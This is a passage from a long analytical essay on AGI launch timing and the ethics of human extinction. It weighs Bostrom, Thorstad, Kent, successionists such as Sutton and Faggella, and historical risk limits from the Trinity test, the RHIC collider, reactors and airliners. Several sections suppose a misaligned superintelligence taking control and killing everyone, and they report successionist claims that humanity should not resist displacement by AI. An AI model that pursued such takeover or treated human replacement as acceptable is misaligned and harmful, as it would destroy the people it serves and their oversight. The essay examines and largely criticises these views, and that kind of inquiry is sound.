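The last row shows that if the world is dangerous and safety research is slow, even someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival should launch AGI almost at once. Binder points out that if background risk never falls below some fixed level, humanity will eventually die out, so it should launch AGI at some point, however dangerous the launch is.

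He also found that publishing a safety technique could make extinction more likely. A government that feared a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction, and expected AGI risk to fall by 10% a year, would launch AGI once the risk fell to about 9%. For humanity as a whole, with a background risk of 0.1% a year, the right threshold would be about 1%. A published technique that cut the risk from 12% to 5% could therefore persuade that government to launch years too early.

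### Do people who are never born lose anything?

On a person-affecting view, these calculations count a loss that nobody suffers, because the future people never exist. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that, on this view, if nobody now alive could expect a vastly longer life, extinction would mean each existing person lost about 40 years of life, a disaster of roughly the same order as world poverty or disease. If some people now alive might live long enough to benefit from space colonisation, a person-affecting utilitarian would also have to care about how soon it happens.

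One of his footnotes describes a problem with the view. Almost any large decision changes who meets whom and which children they conceive, so different choices lead to almost entirely different people in the distant future. On this view, a government that buried waste that sickened people 300 years later would have harmed no one if those people would not have been born under a different policy. Most people would still think the government had done something wrong.

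Derek Parfit, in a passage Bostrom quotes, asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. If only existing people count, the difference between the two wars is far smaller than the difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the wars was much larger, because killing everyone also ends a history that might have gone on for a billion years. He acknowledged that most people disagree, so the example will mainly persuade those who already care about that history.

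Someone who merely suspects that future people count has a further reason to wait. Bostrom argues that our understanding of what is valuable may be badly confused, and that survivors can correct their mistakes. This is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't establish how much weight to give the suspicion. If we multiply even a small probability that future people count by 10⁵² lives, the result will outweigh every other consideration, and Bostrom himself calls it an open question how to act under moral uncertainty.

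### How much future is there to lose?

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future people count in full. His objection is that a dangerous world doesn't have much of a future to save. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts with a model in which every century has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future beyond this century is

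v(1 − r)/r.

At a constant extinction risk of 20% per century, the expected value of the future is only four centuries' worth. At 0.1% it is 999. If v is the value of one century and r is the risk per century, surviving the present century is worth v more than this, or v/r in total. That is five centuries' worth at the higher risk, so removing one percentage point of this century's risk is worth 1% of five centuries, or five years of human existence, compared with Bostrom's figure of ten million years.

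The difference comes from Bostrom's figure of a billion years for humanity's future. For humanity to last that long on average, the risk of extinction per century would have to be about one in ten million, but many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 10% or 20%.

Assuming that the future will improve adds less to the value of reducing extinction risk than one might expect. Thorstad considers a case in which a century's value grows with the square of its distance from now, so the tenth century from now is 100 times as valuable as this one and the twentieth is 400 times. If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, cutting this century's risk to 18% is still worth only about 4.5 present centuries. The same relative cut would be worth almost 50,000 present centuries if the risk were 0.2% per century.

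Anyone who believes both that the present is very dangerous and that the future is vast has to think the danger will soon pass. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. If the 20% risk lasted for two centuries and then dropped to 0.1%, the cut to 18% would be worth 16 centuries. If it lasted for twenty centuries, the cut would be worth less than half of one. He compares this to having a 20% chance of dying every day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to do everything possible to survive. If it lasts all year, you will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time you have.

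Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass. Carl Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad finds this too vague to support such a large fall in risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the risks people worry about most come more from technology than from consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that can deflect asteroids could also be used to send one towards Earth. According to the forum post *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, he argues in a later working paper that leading models exaggerate the value of reducing existential risk by many orders of magnitude.

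However, Thorstad leaves open the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period. Bostrom gave reasons in 2013 to expect low risk in a technologically mature civilisation: it would have colonies that could survive a disaster on any one planet, few dangerous technologies left to discover, and superintelligent advice. If successful AGI leads to such a civilisation, a failed attempt that causes extinction does lose the vast future. Thorstad's argument is therefore of little use to people who would take the risk because they think AGI will make humanity safe. People can still use it if they want AGI only for longer lives or greater wealth and expect the world to stay dangerous.

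### Tiny chances of enormous value

Bostrom's numbers also make some readers suspicious of the whole method. He calculates that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸, or a hundred million, expected lives, even if humanity never leaves Earth. He then gives the estimate of 10⁵² lives a 1% chance of being right, and values cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point at 10²⁰ lives, but his own inputs give 10³⁰. This ten-billion-fold error makes no difference to his conclusion, which is a good reason to be wary of arguments like this.

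That suspicion is strongest when a tiny change in probability has to outweigh a guaranteed benefit, such as curing people now. It has little bearing on whether to launch an AGI with a 5% chance of killing everyone, because 5% is not tiny and the dead would include all eight billion people alive today.

The loss of future generations does count against accepting near-certain extinction for a small chance of 10⁵² lives. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are free, happy and at peace. They doubt that any future could be good enough to justify giving this up for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better. One way to explain this intuition is that value has an upper limit and their utopia is already well on the way to it. If humanity could get 80% of the way without AGI, the highest extinction risk worth taking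 for the rest would be 20%, even if success were certain to bring the best possible future. A limit on value therefore reduces the possible gain from launching AGI much more than the loss from extinction.

### Delay has dangers of its own

The strongest impersonal reason to hurry is that superintelligence might protect humanity from other dangers. Bostrom argued in 2002 that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence sooner or later, and that having it early would reduce other risks, for instance by speeding up defences against self-replicating nanotechnology. We can use Binder's background hazard to check how much this protection matters.

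If the risk from AGI is 5% and falls by a fifth of its value each year, waiting is better than launching unless the background risk is above about 1.2% a year, which would mean a 69% chance of extinction within a century. Ord's estimate of existential risk by 2100, which Thorstad cites, is one in six for all causes together, or roughly 0.2% a year. At that background risk, launching is better only once the AGI risk is below about 0.9%, so waiting is clearly better at 5%. But if safety research cuts the AGI risk by only a hundredth of its value each year, a background risk of 0.06% a year is enough to justify launching now. The case for hurrying therefore depends mostly on how quickly safety research reduces the risk.

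The background risk also depends on what people do while they wait. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord notes that natural extinction risk is small and that progress seems to be adding larger risks. If a future invention is going to cause human extinction, advancing all progress by a year only makes extinction happen a year earlier. A pause that also slowed work on engineered viruses would gain time with little downside. A pause on AGI alone would let that work continue, and AI systems just short of AGI could make it easier. Bostrom expects such systems to raise death rates more readily than lower them, and in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he gives this as one reason to keep pauses short.

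### Refusing without counting the unborn

A person who gives no weight to future generations can still reject the gamble. She may doubt that AGI would give most people centuries more of life, or think that a few years of safety research are worth waiting for.

The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes at length in 2013, held that we owe some loyalty to humanity's future, which he saw as a vast project that people already share. It includes the search for knowledge, the arts, the hope for a more just society, and the lives of our children and grandchildren. His claim goes further than Kulveit's point that ordinary people want the world to continue, since a duty of loyalty would bind even someone who had no such wish. Bostrom adds that we may have a duty to our ancestors to pass on what they left us. These duties would give us reasons to avoid extinction that don't depend on life expectancy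 or on owing anything to people who may never be born.

He also suggests reasoning from smaller cases: if a small genocide is wrong and a large one is no less wrong, killing everyone must be wrong too. This argument fits the question less well, because genocide is deliberate and extinction from AGI would be an accident. A closer comparison is someone who risks other people's lives for a good cause, whom we usually judge by how large the risk was and how much good taking it could do.

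Adams's appeal to loyalty is a serious reason not to gamble with the human project, even if AI successors might carry on parts of it. But earlier generations took risks with it too, and we can't tell from loyalty alone whether a one-in-a-hundred chance of ending it is too high, or a one-in-a-million chance.

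## Would extinction matter less if AI systems succeeded us?

A superintelligence that killed everyone would probably keep running afterwards. Some people think this makes human extinction a smaller loss, or no loss at all, because AI systems could carry on whatever was valuable about us. A system or civilisation that did this would be a successor to humanity, and people who would gladly hand the world to one are called successionists.

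### Mind children, artilects and worthy successors

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the classic statement of this idea in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that what awaits us is "not oblivion" but a future best described as "postbiological or even supernatural", in a passage that Rasmus prints with a review of the book. Moravec thought biology was wasteful because, although our genes usually outlive us in our relatives, much of what we work hard to learn dies with us.

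Hans Moravec expected many people to move their minds into computers and live on there. He also expected robots that had never been human to take over from us. In his later book *Robot*, as quoted by the bookseller AbeBooks, he calls such machines "children of our minds" that will learn our skills and "share our goals and values".

The philosopher Émile Torres, who strongly opposes both hopes, distinguishes between them in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026). Torres writes that successionists want autonomous machines to displace us, whereas most of Silicon Valley's transhumanists want to become the new beings themselves. Torres thinks both lead to the end of our species, because enhanced "posthumans" would have no reason to keep ordinary people around. That prediction may be right, but people who willingly turned themselves into something else would not have died, and the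 risk in building AGI is that everyone dies.

In 2008 Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher then at Xiamen University in China, predicted in *The Artilect War* that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", machines with minds trillions of trillions of times more capable than ours. He put the risk of extermination at the centre of the dispute. Cosmists would want to build artilects, Terrans would want to stop them, and Cyborgs would try to become artilects by adding parts to their own brains. In the Vice interview *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, he said that Cosmists see the next level of intelligence as human destiny, while Terrans put human beings first.

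Cosmists can support building artilects without wanting anyone to die. *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* describes the Terrans' fear that artilects might one day decide we are a pest and get rid of us, a risk they think Cosmists accept by building them. Terrans who believed this might try to kill the Cosmists first, which is why de Garis expected a major war.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the method of training AI systems by reward), thinks AI, or people augmented with AI, will inevitably succeed us. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that no group with a single point of view runs the world, so nobody can stop the process. He also argued that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He thinks we can choose to regard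 AIs as our offspring and be proud of them, or to be horrified.

In the talk abstract *The future of AI*, Sutton recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist the succession.

Even if all four steps are correct, it doesn't follow that we should stop resisting. Each person's death is inevitable too, and people still try to postpone it. The steps also don't settle when succession happens, what the successor is like or whether humans survive alongside it, since a system can gain power without killing anyone. Patel accepted all four steps but replied that kinship doesn't guarantee a good successor. Nazis were human, he said, and we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. He suggested that we try to give AIs sound values, as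 parents do with children. Sutton doubted that everyone could agree on any values but thought that change should be voluntary, "rather than imposed on people".

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be an intelligence so powerful and wise that you "would gladly prefer" it, over humanity, to "determine the future path of life itself". He calls this a worthy successor. In 2025 he held a symposium for about 100 people in San Francisco, described in a Wired account carried by the Center for Genetics and Society. On Faggella's podcast, the cosmologist Martin Rees named a more specific condition for a successor. According to the title of the episode, *Martin Rees*, we should step aside if AI systems are conscious.

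### Better than us, or better than nothing

It is easy to overcount successionists, because a person can welcome digital life without wanting people to die out. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, comes close to being one, judging by Max Tegmark's account of an argument between Page and Elon Musk. Tegmark, a physicist who was there, writes in his 2017 book *Life 3.0* that Page defended digital life as the desirable next step and accused Musk of being "speciesist". Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, repeats the journalist David A. Price's name for the people he counts as successionists, "cheerful apocalyptics".

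In October 2026, Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Many readers took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that Gary Marcus read it this way and found it terrifying. Musk did not say in the post what should happen to people afterwards.

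Others would accept rule by machines only as the lesser evil. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the big companies and who expected a superintelligence, with luck a kind one, to rule everybody permanently. He said he would prefer a different outcome, but that this one was much better than what he feared most, "that we might all die".

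His fear and his consolation concern different events, because people ruled by an AI are still alive. A public dispute in November 2026 was likewise about who governs, and nobody in it defended extinction. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) described a debate over whether people should willingly step aside for AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to "surrender human free will", and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

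*Why I am not a successionist* supports trying to build a worthy successor if human extinction were nearly inevitable, much as a dying person makes a will. But it rejects the view that we should choose a successor because it would be better than our own descendants. Only people who hold that view have a reason to accept a higher risk of extinction. Someone who merely finds a universe populated by AI successors less bad than an empty one can still want the risk to be as low as possible.

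### An asteroid leaves nothing behind

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" argues for putting safety before speed because extinction would destroy a vast future. One effective altruist has argued that utilitarians can't simply apply this argument to AI, because an AI that killed everyone, unlike an asteroid, might go on to settle the galaxy. For someone who counts well-being equally wherever it occurs, the loss from extinction would then be only the difference in value between the AI's future and the one humanity would have had.

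On this account, people who want to delay AI for the sake of the long-term future are mostly attached to the human species itself. They may be entitled to that attachment, but it isn't part of utilitarianism. The critic agrees that extinction would be a disaster for the people it killed. But if we set the distant future aside, the choice is between the risk to people now alive and the cures they would miss if AI were delayed, which is the trade-off in Bostrom's surgery comparison. The critic thinks speeding AI up looks like the sensible personal choice for anyone who puts the extinction risk below about 15%.

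Whether the distant future does drop out depends on how close the two futures are in value. Let s be the value of the successors' future as a fraction of the value of a future that people survive to shape. If a delay cuts the risk of extinction by ΔP, and the future lasts T years, the longest delay worth accepting is roughly

d = T × ΔP × (1 − s).

For a billion-year future, reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to 10 million years if the successors' future is worthless (s = 0), as in Bostrom's original argument. If their future is 90% as good as ours, it still justifies a delay of up to a million years. A ten-year delay stops being worthwhile only when s is above 0.999999, which means the successors' future must be worth, on average, almost exactly as much as ours or more.

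The critic answers that nobody knows which future would be better, so we should suspend judgement. But not knowing which is better is different from knowing that they are equally good. The stakes are so large that even slightly favouring the human future makes long delays worthwhile again. If utilitarians slightly favoured the machine future instead, they would have an overwhelming reason to want humanity replaced, which should make them doubt whether they can trust the calculation at all.

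Delaying AGI would be pointless only if the AI successors had experiences, or something else that matters morally, if those experiences were good, and if waiting could not lead to better successors.

### Would anyone be there to enjoy it?

Most utilitarians would see no more value in a galaxy of machines that felt nothing than in an empty one. The critic points out that many effective altruists are functionalists, who think consciousness depends on what a system computes and not on what it is made of. Functionalists have little reason to rule out conscious machines, but they can't be sure an AI successor would be conscious, because a system could be very capable without doing the computations that produce experience. Just over half the respondents in Severin Field's survey agreed that some AIs may have welfare that matters, which is a much weaker claim than that any successor would have it.

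A commenter also asked the critic whether a thermostat has preferences, or a plant that grows towards the light. The critic answered that economic pressure will make AIs far more like persons than either, and that people who warn of an AI takeover already assume that AIs will have preferences of their own. If AIs have none, there is less to fear from them, and if they do, a utilitarian who values satisfied preferences should count theirs. The commenter replied that acting like an agent may not be enough to have preferences that matter morally. That seems right, because a system only has to be good at steering events towards some result to be dangerous. A chess program, for example, can beat nearly everyone, but people don't think it is harmed when it loses.

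### Would their lives be good ones?

Several people objected that AIs will probably not care about what we care about, so a universe they control will be worse by our standards. The critic asked whose standards those were, and argued that the objection sounds parochial if you replace "human values" with "North American values". The critic added that AIs won't be random minds, because developers will have trained them on human writing.

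An AI that succeeded us in this scenario would have killed eight billion people in pursuit of something its developers never intended. That is strong evidence that its goals are far from ours, but weaker evidence about how it would treat other AIs like itself, since humans have wiped out many species and plenty of human lives still go well. However, there might be no other AIs like it, because it could carry out a fixed goal without creating a population of happy minds, or any minds besides itself.

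A commenter on the LessWrong post *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* adds that if a formula for value favours a uniform cloud of gas, we should doubt the formula. The same commenter can imagine people who one day come to know their AI as so compassionate and intelligent that they choose to let it carry on in place of biological children.

The critic compares replacement by AI to the ordinary turnover of generations. Everyone alive today will die, and people who don't yet hold office or own anything will take over the world. But parents pass on their genes and have about two decades to pass on their culture, so each generation shares most of its values with the last. One reply was that we also inherit obligations from earlier generations and owe something to the next, so we have no right to trade the next generation's influence away to machines. *Why I am not a successionist*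 contrasts the evolution of humans from apes with a scenario in which chimpanzees farm llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and kind, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet.

The critic proposes a test of whether most people care about the species at all. In one scenario, everyone now alive gets a hundred years in utopia and then dies painlessly, after which sentient aliens settle the world. In the other, everyone gets two hellish years and a painful death, and an unrelated group of humans replaces them. Most people would surely pick the first. But the lives in the first scenario are so much better that this choice shows only that people don't value the species above everything else. A fairer test would offer everyone the same life in both scenarios and vary only who came afterwards.

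### Waiting for better successors

Even if AI will replace us whatever we do, making the successors' future 1% better would justify a delay of up to 1% of a billion years, the same 10 million years as before. An impartial person who cares about the machines therefore has as much reason to wait as someone who cares about humans, as long as there is more to learn about which systems can feel and how to make their lives good.

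If humanity survives, its future can still be non-biological. Most of the 10⁵² lives in Bostrom's estimate are minds running on computers. People can find out whether such minds would have experiences before creating them.

Humanity might not try to bring about a good future. Forethought warns that the future is likely to be far from ideal by default, and that human values will change a great deal over long periods anyway. A handover to AIs that pursue what is good would therefore only have to improve on that future to be worthwhile. Forethought also suggests a compromise in which present values govern the region of space around us, while AIs use distant regions to produce as much value as possible. These are fair points against assuming that people will choose well, but they support only a deliberate handover to AIs with good aims, and people would have to be alive to agree to the compromise.

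### Dying out and no longer existing

Torres distinguishes going extinct, the process of dying out, from being extinct, the condition afterwards in which there are no people. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or early death, but they disagree about whether being extinct would itself be bad.

On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only to the extent that going extinct is bad. On a further-loss view, being extinct is also a loss. Pro-extinctionists hold that being extinct would be better than carrying on, usually because life contains so much suffering or because people do so much damage to nature. Torres, who mostly favours an equivalence view, applies all three views to a superintelligence.

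| View | A superintelligence kills everyone | It persuades everyone not to have children | What a worthy successor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | As bad as a catastrophe can be | Not bad, if people choose freely | Nothing |
| Further loss | Terrible, above all for what never happens | Still very bad | May remove much of the further loss |
| Pro-extinction | The killing is terrible, but the world afterwards is better | Good | Could make things worse, if it suffers or does damage too |

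A sudden, painless death for everyone is a harder case for the equivalence view. Epicureans, who hold that death does not harm the person who dies, would find little to object to. Most others would say that eight billion people had lost the rest of their lives. If there were any warning, the victims would also suffer in a way that victims of other disasters don't, because nothing they cared about would outlast them.

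Some people with a further-loss view avoid the problem by defining "humanity" broadly. Bostrom has used the word to mean intelligent life that originates on Earth, which could include an AI. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* finds a similar ambiguity in "existential risk", which most people take to mean the end of our species. Two people can therefore agree that humanity must survive even though only one of them would mind if every human died and a conscious machine took over.

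AI successors would also make up for some of the losses from extinction better than others. Happy machines could replace the future happiness that would be lost. But machines might continue only some unfinished human projects of the kind Robert Adams had in mind. For example, they might complete our physics but have no interest in our music or in remembering the people who made it.

Even admirable AI successors would not reduce the harm of extinction to people now alive. They could only reduce the further loss that extinction involves on an impersonal view, where the value of the future doesn't depend on who lives in it.

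Successionists mostly want a particular kind of successor. Moravec expected machines that shared our goals, Faggella wants one wise enough that we would gladly give way to it, and Sutton wants the change to be voluntary. In an unintended extinction, the developers fail to give the system the goals they intended, and it kills everyone. The system might still turn out to be conscious and happy, but only by luck, because nobody would have chosen it as a successor.

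## How small a risk have other dangerous technologies been held to?

The economists' cutoffs depended mostly on each modeller's assumptions. Another way to look for a limit is to ask how much risk people have allowed in other dangerous projects. At least twice in the twentieth century, physicists had to consider whether an experiment might destroy the world.

### Setting fire to the air

By 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who went on to lead the design of the first atomic bomb, had thought of a way such a bomb might burn the whole atmosphere, which Hans Bethe later called a "terrible possibility". The explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. This would release energy, which would heat the surrounding air and make more nitrogen fuse.

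To check whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, physicists compared how fast fusion would add energy to the hot air with how fast the air would lose energy as its electrons gave off radiation. The fire could spread only if the gain was larger than the loss. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, who wrote up the calculation in 1946, found that the loss was always larger. It fell to about 1.6 times the gain at roughly a hundred billion degrees, but heating enough air to that temperature would take far bigger bombs than anyone was planning. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Bethe, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said that physicists knew the answer before the first test in July 1945.

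The project's best-known risk limit comes from Arthur Compton, another of its leaders. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him for a magazine in 1959. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

Probably no one calculated such a figure. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) found no probability in the 1946 analysis, nor anything from which to derive one. Bethe told Kent, a physicist, through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". In the 1970s Bethe had written that igniting the atmosphere was "simply impossible", not a matter of probabilities. The number has also changed in the retelling. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*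 gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

Kent still thinks Compton probably gave the three-in-a-million figure, because Compton never corrected Buck's article. If so, one leader of a wartime project would accept a risk of roughly three in a million at most, when the alternative he had in mind was losing the war to the Nazis. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that is around 7,000 expected deaths. But Buck also quotes Compton as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to "run the chance" of ending mankind. Taken literally, that allows no risk.

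### The collider and the 120 deaths

The second case, which is better documented, is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, in New York State. It smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Before it opened in 2000, some people feared it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that would turn ordinary nuclei into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth.

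Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think a particle collider couldn't destroy the Earth. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. One team used the Moon's survival to calculate upper bounds on the risk, and another used the rate at which stars explode. Kent multiplied such bounds by the six billion people then alive to get upper bounds on the expected number of deaths.

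| Source of the bound | Highest risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of the Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Rate of exploding stars, main result | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Survival of the Moon, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |

A one in 50 million chance of killing everyone on Earth meant an expected toll of about 120 deaths, given the world's population at the time. Kent argues that nobody would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public, whatever physicists might learn from it. On the standard assumption that people are averse to risk, a gamble with the same expected toll is at least as bad. The leader of a panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

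The physicists also made plain mistakes. The team that studied exploding stars wrote that the collider could safely run for 500 million years, but at the yearly risk their bound allows, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%. The other team's first draft called a bound of about one in 10,000 "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the phrase after Kent complained, but he understood that the American government had already approved the collider based partly on that draft.

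These figures are upper bounds on the collider's risk, and the true risk may well have been zero. Kent's test is whether we would go ahead if we knew the risk was equal to the bound. If not, the bound alone isn't good enough, and the case for safety has to rest on the theory.

### From nuclear waste to 10⁻¹⁵

To find a better limit, Kent started from British rules on burying nuclear waste. These told operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people until it was below one in a million a year. A typical accident of this kind might kill about five people, so the rules tolerate about 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. To keep expected deaths from extinction at the same level, the yearly probability would have to be

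5 × 10⁻⁶ / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵,

or one in a million billion. Kent thinks the limit should be well below this, because people mind one huge disaster more than many small ones.

If future lives count, the limit falls much further. Suppose ten billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, each for a century. That makes 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ / 10² = 10¹⁷ lives, about ten million times the number alive today, and lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year.

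These numbers depend on whether we limit the expected number of deaths or the risk to each person. The waste rules protect each person near a site from a risk above one in a million a year. If we applied that individual limit to extinction, a risk of one in a million a year would be acceptable, because nobody would face more than that. This limit is a billion times looser than Kent's, only because it ignores how many people share the risk. That number surely matters somewhat, or endangering the whole world would be no worse than endangering a village. Some regulators give it more weight than Kent does. Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites cut the acceptable probability a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold. But nobody wrote the waste rules or the Dutch guidelines with billions of deaths in mind.

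Kent can be criticized for counting the costs of an experiment and ignoring its benefits, a criticism he calls "partially fair". It doesn't affect the comparison with 120 certain deaths, since people would reject those even with the benefits in view. He accepts that it could make 10⁻¹⁵ too strict, because basic physics might lead to a discovery that saves many lives. But benefits can only justify a risk, not make it negligible, and the physicists had claimed it was negligible. The criticism is much stronger for AGI, because the hoped-for benefits include cures for most diseases. A limit from nuclear waste or particle physics therefore can't settle whether the risk is acceptable for someone who expects those cures.

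Some people at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed a looser standard, the "asteroid test". An asteroid big enough to wipe us out hits the Earth perhaps once in a billion years, so a man-made extinction risk passes the test if it is below one in a billion a year. Kent is not convinced that natural risks can justify man-made ones in this way. He points out that everyone alive will die within about 120 years anyway, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by saying that the number was small compared with natural deaths.

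### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that readers should not believe this figure, even if they can find no fault in the report. It is the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the argument being sound. The probability we want is

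P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the report's argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed and, if it is, the catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, while the report's figure is only one in a billion. The total risk is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

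One in 1,000 is a fair or even lenient estimate of how often experts get things wrong. Ord and his co-authors cite research suggesting that between one in 100 and one in 1,000 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were read as closely as the best ones. They also describe the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Its designers were leading physicists who knew that a mistake could kill people, but they had overlooked how one form of lithium would react.

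The collider is another example. The argument from exploding stars took about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error in each would mean a 0.3% chance that something was wrong. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found an error after RHIC had been running for five years. They pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if the laws of physics let planets blow up easily, any surviving observers would find their own planet intact. Their corrected argument gave a bound of one in a trillion a year, which is again only as reliable as the correction.

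*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a CERN physicist once mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough on its own to support a probability that low, or even Kent's 10⁻¹⁵. A second argument helps if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. CERN's later study of black holes gave three arguments: that they would evaporate, that any which didn't evaporate would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and that any dangerous neutral ones would already have destroyed stars that we can still see.

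Some readers worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that we have no more reason to fear dropping the pencil than not dropping it, so the two fears cancel out. That reply doesn't help with AGI, because researchers have described in some detail how building it could kill everyone. The Moon's survival is evidence that colliders are safe, because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions there countless times. We have no such evidence for AGI, since as far as we know nature has never produced a superintelligence.

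### Reactors and airliners

Nuclear and aviation regulators set numerical targets for risk. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals, accidents at a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden death that people living nearby face from all other accidents. That limit is about one in two million a year. The commission also uses two technical benchmarks. Serious damage to the core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and a large early release of radiation less than once in 100,000 years.

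Under American and European guidance, airliner manufacturers are expected to show that any failure that would destroy the aircraft has a probability of no more than about one in a billion per hour of flight, and that no single fault can cause it. The figure came from accident records. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and faulty systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted the systems in new designs to cause no more than one serious accident in ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind, and divided the allowed risk equally among them.

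These limits have worked well on the whole, but the accidents illustrate what Ord and colleagues warn about. At least five commercial reactor cores have melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years. That rate, about one per 4,000 reactor-years, is worse than the American benchmark, though most of the world's reactors never had to meet it. Boeing had rated a malfunction of the 737 MAX's flight-control software as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would quickly correct it, but the software was then involved in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019. In both industries, investigators studied the wreckage and regulators tightened the rules. Nobody could do this after an extinction, which is a reason to set a much lower limit for AGI than for an airliner.

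### Limits proposed for AI

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his colleagues have proposed keeping existential risk from AI below 0.001% per century. Stuart Russell has suggested limiting the risk of extinction to about one in 100 million per year. The table puts these limits on the same scale as the older ones, using Compton's three in a million, which was for a single test, as the limit for a whole century.

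| Limit | Per year | Per century | Expected deaths per year, with 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 800 |
| Compton, as Buck reported it | 1 in 33 million | 3 in a million | 240 |
| Russell | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million | 80 |
| Asteroid test | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | 8 |
| Kent, present lives only | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹³ | 0.000008 |
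| Kent, with future lives | 10⁻²² | 10⁻²⁰ | less than 10⁻¹² |

Even the loosest of these limits is far below experts' estimates of the risk. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years was 5%, which is 5,000 times the limit from Hendrycks and colleagues. If only a hundredth of that 5% were extinction, the extinction risk would still be 50 times that limit. Some people who build these systems give higher figures, such as the one in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

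Max Tegmark wants companies to calculate the "Compton constant" before they release a superintelligence. He and three co-authors gave that name in 2025 to the probability that a race to AGI ends with humans losing control of the Earth. Tegmark's own estimate was above 90%. The name is an odd choice because Compton's figure was probably a guess. The constant is also an estimate, not a limit, so somebody would still have to decide how high a probability is acceptable.

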